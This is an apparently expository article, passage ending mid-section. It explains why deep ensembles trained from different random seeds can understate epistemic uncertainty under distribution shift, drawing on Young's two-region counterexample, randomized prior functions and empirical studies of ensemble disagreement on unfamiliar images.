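# Why ensembles of randomly initialised networks miss ignorance caused by distribution shift, and what distributionally robust optimisation adds

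## How does an ensemble of neural networks estimate its own ignorance?

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks with the same design, each trained separately on the same data from a different random starting point. Averaging their predictions usually gives better accuracy than a single member. Practitioners also use the spread of the members' predictions on an input to measure how little the ensemble knows about that input. If five networks give five different answers for one photograph, a person should probably check it. The technique belongs to uncertainty quantification, the branch of machine learning that attaches measures of doubt to predictions. In their survey of the field, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but add that the apparent advantage narrows once the individual members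 are properly calibrated.

An ensemble's estimate of its own ignorance can fail under distribution shift, when the data encountered in use differ from the training data. All members learned from the same examples under the same assumption about future data, so they may agree on a wrong answer. One proposed remedy is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model to minimise the worst average loss over a range of possible data distributions.

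### Training a single network

A network that sorts photographs of moles into two classes, harmless and malignant, computes one raw number per class, called a logit, for each photograph. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2.2 and 0 become roughly 0.9 and 0.1. The two probabilities always sum to one, so the network cannot answer "neither", and even a photograph of a shoe gets a probability of being a harmless mole.

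Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when a prediction is bad. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.303. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) explain in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If three in ten moles of a certain appearance are malignant, the expected loss is lowest when the network gives such moles a 0.3 probability of malignancy.

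What one would like to minimise is the risk, the average loss over the whole distribution of inputs and labels. Nobody has that distribution, only a sample from it. Ordinary training therefore minimises the average loss over the N training examples:

empirical risk = (1/N) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example N)

Training a network to minimise its average loss on a sample is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the usual assumption that the training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that future cases come from the same distribution. Given enough examples, a low average loss on the sample is then decent evidence of a low average loss on future cases, but it is much weaker evidence if those cases come from a different distribution. *Learning Credal Ensembles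 via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026), which presents the CreDRO method discussed later, attributes over-optimistic predictions in deployment to this assumption.

The sum above also has no term for an input unlike anything in the training set. At such an input, the network outputs whatever value is given by the function it fitted to the training examples.

### Two reasons for being unsure

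Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate two sources of uncertainty with two questions: will a tossed coin land head or tail, and does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili might answer fifty-fifty both times, but a dictionary would settle only the second question. Uncertainty about the coin is *aleatoric*, which means it comes from noise in the outcome itself. Uncertainty about the word is *epistemic*, which means it comes from not knowing the true relation between inputs and outputs.

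A single softmax output does not distinguish ignorance from randomness in the outcome. An output of (0.5, 0.5) for a mole could mean that half of all moles that look like this are malignant, or that the training set contained almost no such moles. A confident output does not guarantee knowledge either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet misclassified, assigning 83% probability to "typewriter keyboard" for one and 88% to "stone wall" for the other.

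Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. This definition is convenient but somewhat imprecise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what "reducible" means, since a second measurement of each object can separate two classes that overlapped before, removing uncertainty that had looked aleatoric. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. The strongest objection comes from *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), which proves that some ignorance survives any quantity of further data from the training distribution, although one observation from outside that distribution would remove it. Distribution shift can expose exactly this kind of ignorance, so a definition that excludes it would be a poor one here. Defining epistemic uncertainty as lack of knowledge, as Wang and colleagues also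 do, includes it.

### Building the ensemble

The recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues is short. Choose an architecture and a proper scoring rule as the loss. Give each of M networks its own random initial weights, train it on the whole dataset in its own random order, and average the probabilities that the M networks output. Their default is M = 5. In practice one runs the same training program five times and changes only the seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. The architecture, the examples and the objective stay the same throughout. (Some later work averages the logits instead of the probabilities, among it Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*.)

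The members could also have been trained on different data. An older technique called bagging gives each member a random resample of the training set, drawn with replacement, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried it. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and performance got worse in their experiments, so they had a good practical reason to train every member on the same data. All the variety in the ensemble then has to come from the seeds.

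Different random seeds give the members a fair amount of diversity. The loss of a large network has many separate low regions with high barriers between them, and Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the success of deep ensembles to different seeds leading to different regions. Random starts matter less when every member begins from the same pre-trained network, which is now common with large models. Zhou and colleagues point out that such members tend to settle in the same low region and are too similar for averaging to help much.

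### The disagreement formula

Putting a number on the spread takes entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution divides its probability. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H is minus the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, and its unit is the nat. With two classes, H runs from 0 for complete certainty to ln 2 = 0.693 for an even split. The usual score is then:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of the members' own H

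The first term is the ensemble's total uncertainty. The second is the uncertainty that the members express individually, which counts as aleatoric. The difference counts as epistemic, and it estimates the mutual information between the label and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) describes this mutual information as how much knowing the weights would reduce uncertainty about the label.

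Suppose one member outputs (0.9, 0.1) for a mole and another outputs (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693. Each member's own entropy is 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. Here is the same arithmetic for some other pairs:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | H of the average | Average H | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
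| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The score is zero when two members both output (0.5, 0.5), which is sensible if this kind of mole really is equally likely to be harmless or malignant. The score is also zero when both output (0.99, 0.01), whether the mole is harmless or malignant, because the formula doesn't include the correct label.

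*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes the epistemic term as large when the members disagree and zero when they agree. This is correct as arithmetic, but a zero means that the ensemble knows the answer only if the members would have disagreed had they not known it. Young proves that this assumption can fail.

Jain and Bates provide reasonable support for the usual reading. They compared ordinary ensembles with a more thorough estimate of uncertainty, which they made by retraining networks on randomly reweighted versions of the training set. They then divided this estimate into a part due to the data sample and a part due to the random seeds. The seeds accounted for most of it in their experiments, so an ensemble that varied only the seeds would still capture most of the estimated uncertainty. But random reweighting imitates a fresh draw from the same distribution, and their theory also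 assumes that the data come from one distribution and that the model can represent it. Neither part of the estimate therefore includes uncertainty about whether future data will follow that distribution.

### How the data can change

Distribution shift covers several different situations, and a single score is unlikely to handle them all. The mole classifier can illustrate each one.

The proportions of subgroups may change. For example, elderly patients may be rare at the hospital that supplied the training photographs but common at a clinic. If the subgroups are the classes themselves, the correct probability for a given photograph changes too. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) point out in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, that a classifier trained on equal numbers of two classes gives badly calibrated probabilities where one class is rare. Suppose half of the training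 moles were malignant, only one in a hundred is malignant at the clinic, and the photographs within each class look the same as before. An output of 0.9 for malignancy means odds of 9 to 1 under the training proportions. At the clinic the odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Someone who knows both proportions can make this correction with Bayes' theorem. The ensemble's disagreement does not help, since it is zero when all five members output 0.9.

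Inputs may also be corrupted. For example, the clinic's camera may be out of focus and produce blurry pictures of familiar kinds of moles. Researchers imitate this with CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, versions of two standard image datasets with artificial damage at increasing levels of severity.

Other inputs lie outside the *support*, the region to which the training distribution gives positive probability. Examples include the photograph of a shoe and, more worryingly, a picture of a skin disease that no training photograph shows. Researchers can create the same situation in the laboratory by training a network on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and then giving it pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

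Finally, the relation between input and label may change. If pathologists revise their criteria for malignancy, a photograph identical to one in the training set can get a different label. Because the photograph is the same, no score that depends on it alone can reveal the change, however many networks are used.

### Scoring an uncertainty score

Measures of epistemic uncertainty are hard to evaluate because nobody can look up the correct amount of ignorance. The common substitute is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Researchers train a predictor on one dataset, compute the uncertainty score for new inputs of the same kind and for inputs from a different dataset, and check whether the inputs from the different dataset score higher. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), who present *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, justify this test on the grounds that an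 input from a distribution the predictor has never seen is the prototypical case of ignorance.

The result usually appears as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of foreign inputs that score above an alarm threshold against the share of familiar inputs that do, for every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. If three familiar photographs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two foreign ones score 0.3 and 0.5, the foreign photograph scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 83%.

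The test measures only the order of the scores. An ensemble with a disagreement of 0.001 on every familiar input and 0.002 on every foreign one would reach 100%, although a user would read both values as near-certainty. The foreign datasets represent only inputs outside the support of the training data. A good result on them is weak evidence about how the ensemble handles changed proportions, and no evidence about how it handles a changed relation between input and label.

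Wang and colleagues argue that disagreement within an ordinary ensemble mainly reflects chance in the optimisation. They would instead vary the assumption about how closely later data will resemble the training data, by training each member for a different degree of shift. The predictions then form a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions that are all considered possible. Whether this is needed depends on how much an ordinary ensemble can already do. Its members all minimise the same average loss over the same examples. This training assumes that later data will resemble those examples, and because every member shares that assumption, their disagreement may reveal little about whether it holds.

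## Why can differently initialised networks agree where none of them knows the answer?

Proving that an ensemble underestimates its ignorance requires a case where the correct amount is known. In a June 2026 preprint, Young constructs a prediction problem so small that a few lines of arithmetic give this amount. One can then train an ensemble and compare its disagreement with the correct amount.

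### A question the training data cannot answer

The problem has one input, X, which is either 0 or 1. Before any data exist, a fair coin toss sets a hidden bit J to 0 or 1. All training inputs have X = 0, and their labels are fair coin tosses independent of J. At X = 1, the label is J. The task is to predict the label at X = 1.

For example, X = 0 could represent the moles that the training hospital sees, and X = 1 a skin disease that never appears there. J then determines whether that disease is malignant.

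With no data, a sensible person would give the label at X = 1 even odds, which is an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A million labels from X = 0 would not change those odds, because any sequence of those labels is as probable under J = 0 as under J = 1. The mutual information between J and the unknown label, which ensemble disagreement is supposed to estimate, therefore stays at 0.693 nats however many labels from X = 0 the training set contains. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, since a person who knew J would predict the label with certainty. A single label from X = 1 would reveal J and remove all the uncertainty.

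Young also adds noise, so that the label at X = 1 differs from J with probability ε. If ε = 0.1, someone who knew J would predict this label correctly nine times in ten and still have 0.325 nats of uncertainty, so 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats come from not knowing J. Labels from X = 0 do not reduce this amount. A single label from X = 1 reduces it to 0.146 nats on average, even though the label can differ from J. Young proves that k such labels leave at most ρᵏ nats, where ρ = 2√(ε(1 − ε)). Here ρ is 0.6, so ten labels leave at most about 0.006 nats.

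Real training sets rarely exclude a region so completely. Young also works out what happens when a small share η of the training inputs fall at X = 1. More data from the same source then eventually removes the uncertainty, at a geometric rate, but this can take a very large number of examples. If one input in 100,000 comes from X = 1, a training set of 50,000 examples has about a 61% chance of containing none of them, so on average at least 0.61 × 0.368 = 0.22 nats remain. As a rule of thumb, n examples remove almost none of the uncertainty unless η is at least around 1/n. The result therefore also applies when inputs at X = 1 are possible but rare.

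Extra data from the familiar region can even increase the epistemic uncertainty. Young derives an exact expression for how much a new observation Z reduces it, given the existing data D and the unknown label Y:

reduction = I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

The first term is the information Z gives about J. The second is the information Z would give about J if Y were already known. If Z comes from a region where J has no influence, the first term is zero, so the reduction cannot be positive. In the two-region problem both terms are zero. Young also gives a continuous example in which the second term is positive. It uses two models of a random function that behave identically for inputs between −3 and 3 but have different amplitudes outside that range. With the query at 4, the epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.01154 nats with 2 training points to 0.01446 nats with 32. The additional points don't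 help choose between the models, but they sharpen each model's prediction at the query, so the two predictions become easier to tell apart and the choice matters more.

### Uncertainty that only different data can remove

In the noiseless two-region problem the usual measure, mutual information, counts all 0.693 nats as epistemic. The common definition by reducibility counts none of it, if only data from the training distribution are allowed to do the reducing. It would have to be aleatoric instead, although a single label from X = 1 removes it. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure, and proposes three categories:

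| Category | What reduces it | Example for the mole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, for someone who already knows J | Moles of identical appearance, some of them malignant |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | An uncommon mole that the hospital does see |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | A disease that the hospital never sees |

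Parts of this predate Young's work. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, treated the source of an uncertainty and whether it can be reduced as separate questions, and Young credits them for it. Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two categories cannot express all the quantities researchers care about. Young adds the proof and the explicit counterexample.

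Most practitioners would probably reply that by "reducible" they meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same data. Young accepts that few people would defend the narrower reading if asked, but points out that working systems follow it. An active-learning system, which chooses the examples that people should label next, may respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more examples from the usual source. In the two-region problem, it could do so forever without learning anything. This seems to me the part of the argument that matters in practice, whatever one thinks of the dispute over definitions, because a single epistemic score doesn't show whether to collect more of the same data or different data.

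Young proposes a statistical test to find out which of the two is needed. Data from the training distribution never lower the uncertainty when J has no influence on them, so a clear fall in uncertainty as the dataset grows rules that situation out. The test correctly detected no fall in ten trials on a problem where only outside data could help, and detected one in all ten trials on a problem where ordinary data could help. But Young could calculate the true epistemic uncertainty in these problems because the possible models and their probabilities were known in advance. For an ordinary network, one would have to estimate it, usually from ensemble disagreement.

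### Why good training removes the disagreement

Young's collapse theorem concerns networks that learn from many small datasets instead of one. Each dataset has its own hidden J. The network receives the labels from X = 0 as input and outputs a probability for the label at X = 1, which is scored against that label during training. After enough such problems, the network has learned a general procedure for turning a dataset into a prediction. Language models that pick up a task from examples in their prompt are predictors of this kind.

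J is 1 in half of the problems and 0 in the other half, and the labels from X = 0 contain no information about which. When ε = 0.1, a network that always outputs 0.9 as the probability of label 1 has an expected cross-entropy loss of 0.325 if J = 1 and 2.083 if J = 0, an average of 1.204. A network that always outputs 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693 in both cases, and no other output has a lower average loss. This best output is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, the outputs that would be right if J were known to be 1 or 0.

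So every seed has the same target. Young assumes that the network can represent this best prediction, that no other prediction is equally good, and that enough training brings any seed arbitrarily close to it. Under these assumptions, the disagreement goes to zero for any number of members and any reasonable measure of spread. The true epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats however long the training lasts, because it is a property of the problem.

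An ensemble that represented the ignorance properly would have half of its members output 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The disagreement formula gives 0.368 nats for this split. But each of these members has a much higher loss than a member that outputs 0.5, so training to a low loss removes the disagreement that represented the ignorance.

Young used ensembles of eight small networks, each with one hidden layer of 32 units. Each network read 12 uninformative labels and then predicted the label at X = 1, with new problems in every batch. Averaged over ten repetitions of the whole ensemble, the measured disagreement was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000, about a thousandth of the true value of 0.368. The early value was closer to the truth only because the random starting weights still had an influence.

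The members of the collapsed ensemble all output about 0.5, so they are not overconfident. The entropy of their average is 0.693, which is the correct total uncertainty, but the formula wrongly attributes all of it to noise in the outcome. An alarm based on total entropy would still go off at X = 1, but one based on disagreement would not. Checking calibration would not reveal the error either, because across many problems half of the labels at X = 1 are 1. The theorem therefore explains how networks can agree on a probability of 0.5 when none of them knows the answer, but not how five networks come to agree on a confident wrong diagnosis.

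*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) classifies any disagreement between ensemble members by what the user deploys. The disagreement is uncertainty about which model to pick if the user intends to deploy only one member, but part of the predictor's entropy if the user deploys the average as a single predictor.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give an accounting identity that does not require perfectly trained members:

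average member's avoidable loss = loss that averaging removes + avoidable loss of the ensemble

Avoidable loss here means the loss above that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The part that averaging removes appears as disagreement between members. The remaining term contains the errors that members share, which disagreement cannot reveal. In the two-region problem with ε = 0.1, each collapsed member has a loss of 0.693 and the best possible loss is 0.325, so the avoidable loss is 0.368. Averaging eight identical predictions removes none of this loss, so all of it stays in the remaining term.

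Disagreement between networks can shrink towards zero as they get larger, but it doesn't have to. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes one case where it does. If every member is itself an ensemble, disagreement between members shrinks towards zero as the inner ensembles grow, as it does between random forests when trees are added. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found in several families of public language models that a tenfold increase in size cut disagreement by roughly 24 to 37%, and the ignorance that disagreement doesn't reveal by roughly 42 to 53%. Disagreement therefore revealed a larger share of the ignorance in larger models, although the exact figures depend on an estimate of the lowest achievable loss.

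### Disagreement left over from the starting weights

All members of an ordinary deep ensemble learn from the same dataset. If that dataset has no examples at X = 1, the loss contains no term for X = 1, and nothing pushes the members' predictions there towards 0.5 or any other value. Young studies this situation in a linear model with more weights than training examples.

For example, suppose each ensemble member predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example is x = (1, 0) with label 3. Gradient descent moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because x₂ is zero in the example and changing w₂ doesn't affect the loss. After training, all members agree on the training example, but at the query (0, 1) each outputs its own starting value of w₂. If the starting weights have variance α², so do these predictions.

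The general formula has the same form. Let P_N be the projection onto the directions that the data leave free, meaning that P_N x is what remains of an input x after one subtracts everything that is a combination of training inputs. The variance of the ensemble's predictions at x is then

α²‖P_N x‖²

To say how large the variance ought to be, one needs an assumption about where the true weights come from. Suppose that nature draws each of them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². For noiseless labels, the correct remaining variance at x is

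τ²‖P_N x‖²

The ensemble's variance matches the correct variance only if α equals τ. In the two-weight example, take α = 0.1 and τ = 1. At (0, 1), the ensemble's variance is 0.01 and the correct variance is 1, so the ensemble understates the variance by a factor of 100. With α = 10, it would overstate the variance by the same factor. But engineers choose α to make training run smoothly, without considering how far the true weights might lie from zero.

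Young checked the formula with 60 weights and 20 training examples, using gradient descent to train ensembles of 256 members for 11 values of α between about 0.03 and 10. The measured variances matched the formula with a median relative error of 1.9%, and they crossed the correct value only where α happened to equal τ.

Young says that the epistemic uncertainty appears in neither the collapsed nor the linear formula for disagreement. I think this is too strong for the linear ensemble. The factor ‖P_N x‖² appears in both its variance and the correct variance, so the ratio between them is (α/τ)² for every input. With τ = 1, an ensemble with α = 0.1 gives values 100 times too small but ranks all inputs correctly, so its AUROC in an out-of-distribution test would be the same as that of a perfectly scaled ensemble. This assumes that the true weights vary equally in all directions. If they don't,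 the ranking can be wrong too.

Weight decay, a common training option, adds a penalty to the loss that pulls all weights towards zero. In the two-weight example, nothing else acts on w₂, so enough training brings w₂ to zero in every member. All members then predict 0 at (0, 1), although the one dataset they learned from contains no information about this input. Linear members can therefore agree on an unsupported answer without the training on many datasets that the collapse theorem requires.

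### Real networks lie somewhere in between

Neither theorem describes a standard deep ensemble of image classifiers. Such an ensemble learns from one dataset, so the collapse theorem as stated doesn't apply, and its members are not linear. Young suggests that practical ensembles, with their limited training time and tuned starting weights, fall between the two cases. This is plausible but unproven, and it doesn't settle which influence dominates at a particular input.

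*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies random-feature models, which are somewhat closer to real networks. In these models, the seed determines the hidden layer's random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. As in a large neural network, there are more adjustable weights than training examples.

The average of infinitely many such models provably makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The models' disagreement at an input, measured as variance, is therefore the expected squared difference between one finite model's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model. It measures how much the prediction would change if the network were much wider. It does not measure whether the training data settle the answer, because a wider network learns from the same examples.

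Earlier theory reached a more favourable conclusion by treating the random features as Gaussian, which Dern and colleagues argue the features of real networks are not. With Gaussian features, the ensemble's variance is proportional to the predictive variance of a Gaussian process, a classical model that many researchers regard as the standard for uncertainty estimates. A ReLU unit, however, computes max(0, ω·x) for a weight vector ω. If there are more training inputs than input dimensions, the values of ω·x at the training inputs generally determine ω, and hence also the value at any new input. The Gaussian calculation treats part of a feature's value at a new input as random and independent of its values at the training inputs, but ReLU units have no such part.

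Random-feature models never learn their hidden layer, and the paper acknowledges that they cannot fully explain how neural networks behave. In its experiments on a housing dataset, trained networks showed a similar but weaker pattern.

### Starting from a Bayesian prior

Defenders of ensembles reply to the linear result that, if arbitrary starting weights are the problem, the members can start from weights that reflect a prior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over possible answers before seeing the data, and the posterior is that distribution updated on the data. An ensemble whose members were random draws from the posterior would disagree by the right amount. In the noiseless linear problem, setting α = τ is enough to achieve this.

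Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to do this when labels are noisy. They were motivated by a case where networks agree without knowing the answer. If a learning agent has never received a reward and trains an ensemble to predict future rewards, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never been. The agent then has no reason to explore.

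Their remedy for linear models has two ingredients. Each member learns from its own copy of the labels with fresh random noise added, and each is pulled towards its own random draw from the prior, called an anchor. With noise variance σ² and prior variance τ², member k minimises

sum of (noisy label − prediction)² + (σ²/τ²) × ‖weights − anchor k‖²

For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the result is provably an exact draw from the posterior. In the two-weight example, ordinary weight decay pulls w₂ to zero in every member, but anchoring pulls it to a different random value in each. These values have variance τ², which is correct.

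Osband and colleagues also developed a version for deep networks. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a prior function, which is a second network whose random weights never change. The trainable network is adjusted until the sum fits the data. Members should therefore agree near the data, while far from it nothing forces the trainable networks to cancel the differences between the prior functions. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, these ensembles did considerably better than ensembles without a prior mechanism. However, they acknowledge that the proof does not apply to nonlinear networks.

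Young accepts this mechanism and says the inflation theorem covers the opposite case, where engineers follow the usual practice of not drawing the starting weights from a prior. So the repair proposed in the reply works for linear models, but it works for ordinary deep ensembles only to the extent that their default starting weights happen to form a good prior.

The repair also requires someone to choose τ. In the two-weight example, every value of τ is compatible with a perfect fit. The learned w₁ = 3 may suggest a plausible size for w₂, but only if we assume that the direction the data never covered resembles the one they did. Distribution shift casts doubt on a similar assumption. An anchored ensemble at least makes the assumption explicit, so a person can change it.

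A prior function also would not prevent the collapse in Young's experiment. The networks there train on labels at the query itself, from many problems with different values of J. The best output for the sum of a network and its prior function is therefore still 0.5, and with enough capacity and training every ensemble member would reach it.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes another fix, the repulsive ensemble, which adds a term to the training objective that pushes the members apart to cover a wider range of plausible solutions. This addresses members that have converged on similar functions. But one still has to decide how strongly to push them apart, and the data provide little basis for that choice in regions they don't cover.

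### When agreement is deserved

Not all agreement is suspicious. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses the reverse of Young's situation, a case where the data fully determine the function and only the weights remain uncertain.

Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the weights but leaves every prediction the same. A network with five hidden units has 120 such arrangements. If the network is larger than necessary, it has infinitely many equivalent versions, because two units can together produce the output of one. For example, a ReLU unit can be replaced by two copies, with all incoming and outgoing weights of both copies multiplied by √0.5. Each copy then contributes half of the original output, so the total is unchanged.

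Five members can therefore end up with very different weights and still compute the same function. This makes the distance between members' weights an unreliable measure of an ensemble's diversity. Even when different seeds lead to different low-loss regions, the members may still make the same predictions.

Rügamer proves that with unlimited data, the posterior for a network with one hidden layer of exactly the right size consists only of these rearrangements. A deep ensemble has the same kind of limiting distribution, so in this case an ensemble without anchors does match the Bayesian posterior. The variance of its predictions is zero because the data fully determine the function. In experiments with five inputs and five true hidden units, predictions converged to the true function as the dataset grew from 64 to 16,384 examples, while the variance of the weights stayed constant.

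This doesn't contradict Young, who calls the two settings duals of each other. Rügamer deliberately excludes distribution shift and missing features, and assumes that the network can represent the true function and that the data identify it. Under those conditions, agreement between members means knowledge. In the two-region problem the data do not identify J, yet the members can agree just as closely. The disagreement score is zero in both cases, so one needs separate evidence about whether the training data cover the input.

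*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) indicates how much coverage can matter. It tested a five-seed ensemble that predicts features of future observations from an agent's actions. The correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 for actions like those of an agent carrying out its task, but 0.027 for random actions.

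## What do measurements show about ensemble disagreement on unfamiliar data?

Neither of Young's theorems covers ordinary image classifiers, so we have to measure how much these networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The results of the first large study favoured ensembles.

### The early record

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ten-member deep ensembles with several other ways of estimating uncertainty, including dropout and temperature scaling. Dropout runs a single network several times while randomly switching off some of its units, and temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant chosen on held-out data. The image experiments trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on photographs damaged in 16 ways at five levels of severity.

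Besides accuracy, they measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a network is 80% confident about each of 100 photographs but gets 65 right, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

Every method got worse as the images became more damaged. Ensembles had the highest accuracy on damaged images and, at the more severe levels, the lowest calibration error. Temperature scaling did well on lightly damaged images but much worse on heavily damaged ones, so good calibration on familiar data did not ensure good calibration on unfamiliar data. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 members, did better still, but five members gave most of the benefit.

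The results were less reassuring for inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Most methods gave confident predictions when networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST received images from a different dataset, Not-MNIST. However, the predictions of ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 had high entropy on house numbers from SVHN, as they should.

All these measures concern the ensemble's average prediction. That average can be well calibrated even when the members hardly disagree, as in Young's collapsed ensembles, so good calibration on damaged images doesn't show that disagreement caused it.

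### Does disagreement add anything?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) examined disagreement separately. They tested ten five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar test data were new photographs collected by the original procedure, photographs of the same classes from another source, and artificially damaged images.

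They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. As with entropy, the uncertainty of the ensemble's average prediction is the members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement, but disagreement here is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. For two members that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.32 is disagreement and 0.18 is the members' average uncertainty.

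The ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but they were also individually less certain about them. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members' average uncertainty was the same. The difference in disagreement almost disappeared, and in every case it was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. For example, if the members' average uncertainty is 0.3 for both a familiar and an unfamiliar photograph of a cat, their disagreement should be about the same on both.

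This comparison removes part of the signal if unfamiliarity is what made the members uncertain. But it still tests the claim at issue, that disagreement provides information that the members' individual uncertainty does not. Abe and colleagues also show that exact Bayesian inference gives more variance on unfamiliar data after the corresponding adjustment, so the adjustment doesn't force the null result.

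The choice of test data is a better reason for caution, because all the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the networks had trained on. The experiment is therefore informative about blurry photographs of familiar types of mole, but much less so about a skin disease absent from the training data.

The study also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single, much wider network to test whether one larger network can replace an ensemble. Both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer) of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new test set.

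These improvements are closely related to disagreement, because the variance of the members' predictions equals the difference between their mean Brier score and the Brier score of their averaged prediction. Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement estimates how much a larger network would help. This agrees with what Dern and colleagues proved for random-feature models.

Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that perform equally well on familiar data. Among 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, accuracy on familiar images largely predicted accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and ensembles followed the same trend. An earlier control by Ovadia and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They doubled the number of filters in their single networks, and the wider networks did no better on moderately or heavily damaged images. Both results can hold if doubling the filters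 doesn't bring a network up to the ensemble's performance on familiar data. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that a single network that matches an ensemble can be hard to train, and they still recommend ensembles as a convenient way to improve predictions.

### What the seeds capture on familiar data

If disagreement mostly follows the members' individual uncertainty, it may not measure epistemic uncertainty at all. The best defence of it as such a measure is Jain and Bates's comparison of ordinary ensembles with networks retrained on randomly reweighted data.

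For CIFAR-10, they made ten versions of the training set, each with its own random weights on the examples, and trained ten networks from different seeds on each version. They also trained an ordinary ensemble of ten networks on the original data. For every test image, they split the disagreement among the 100 networks into two parts:

seed part = average over versions of (H of that version's average prediction − average H of its networks)

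resampling part = H of the overall average − average over versions of (H of that version's average prediction)

In an example with two versions of the training data and two networks per version, the networks trained on version A output 0.9 and 0.7 as the probability of malignancy, and those trained on version B output 0.7 and 0.5. The version averages are 0.8 and 0.6, and the overall average is 0.7. The seed part of the disagreement is then 0.027 nats and the resampling part is 0.024 nats, for a total of 0.051 nats.

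The experiments covered four classification tasks:

| Task | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The first two columns of numbers are slopes of fitted lines, so they describe typical inputs. On CIFAR-10, the resampling part was about a fifth of the seed part. The ordinary ensemble's disagreement was nearly as large as the seed part, and the two ranked the images in nearly the same order.

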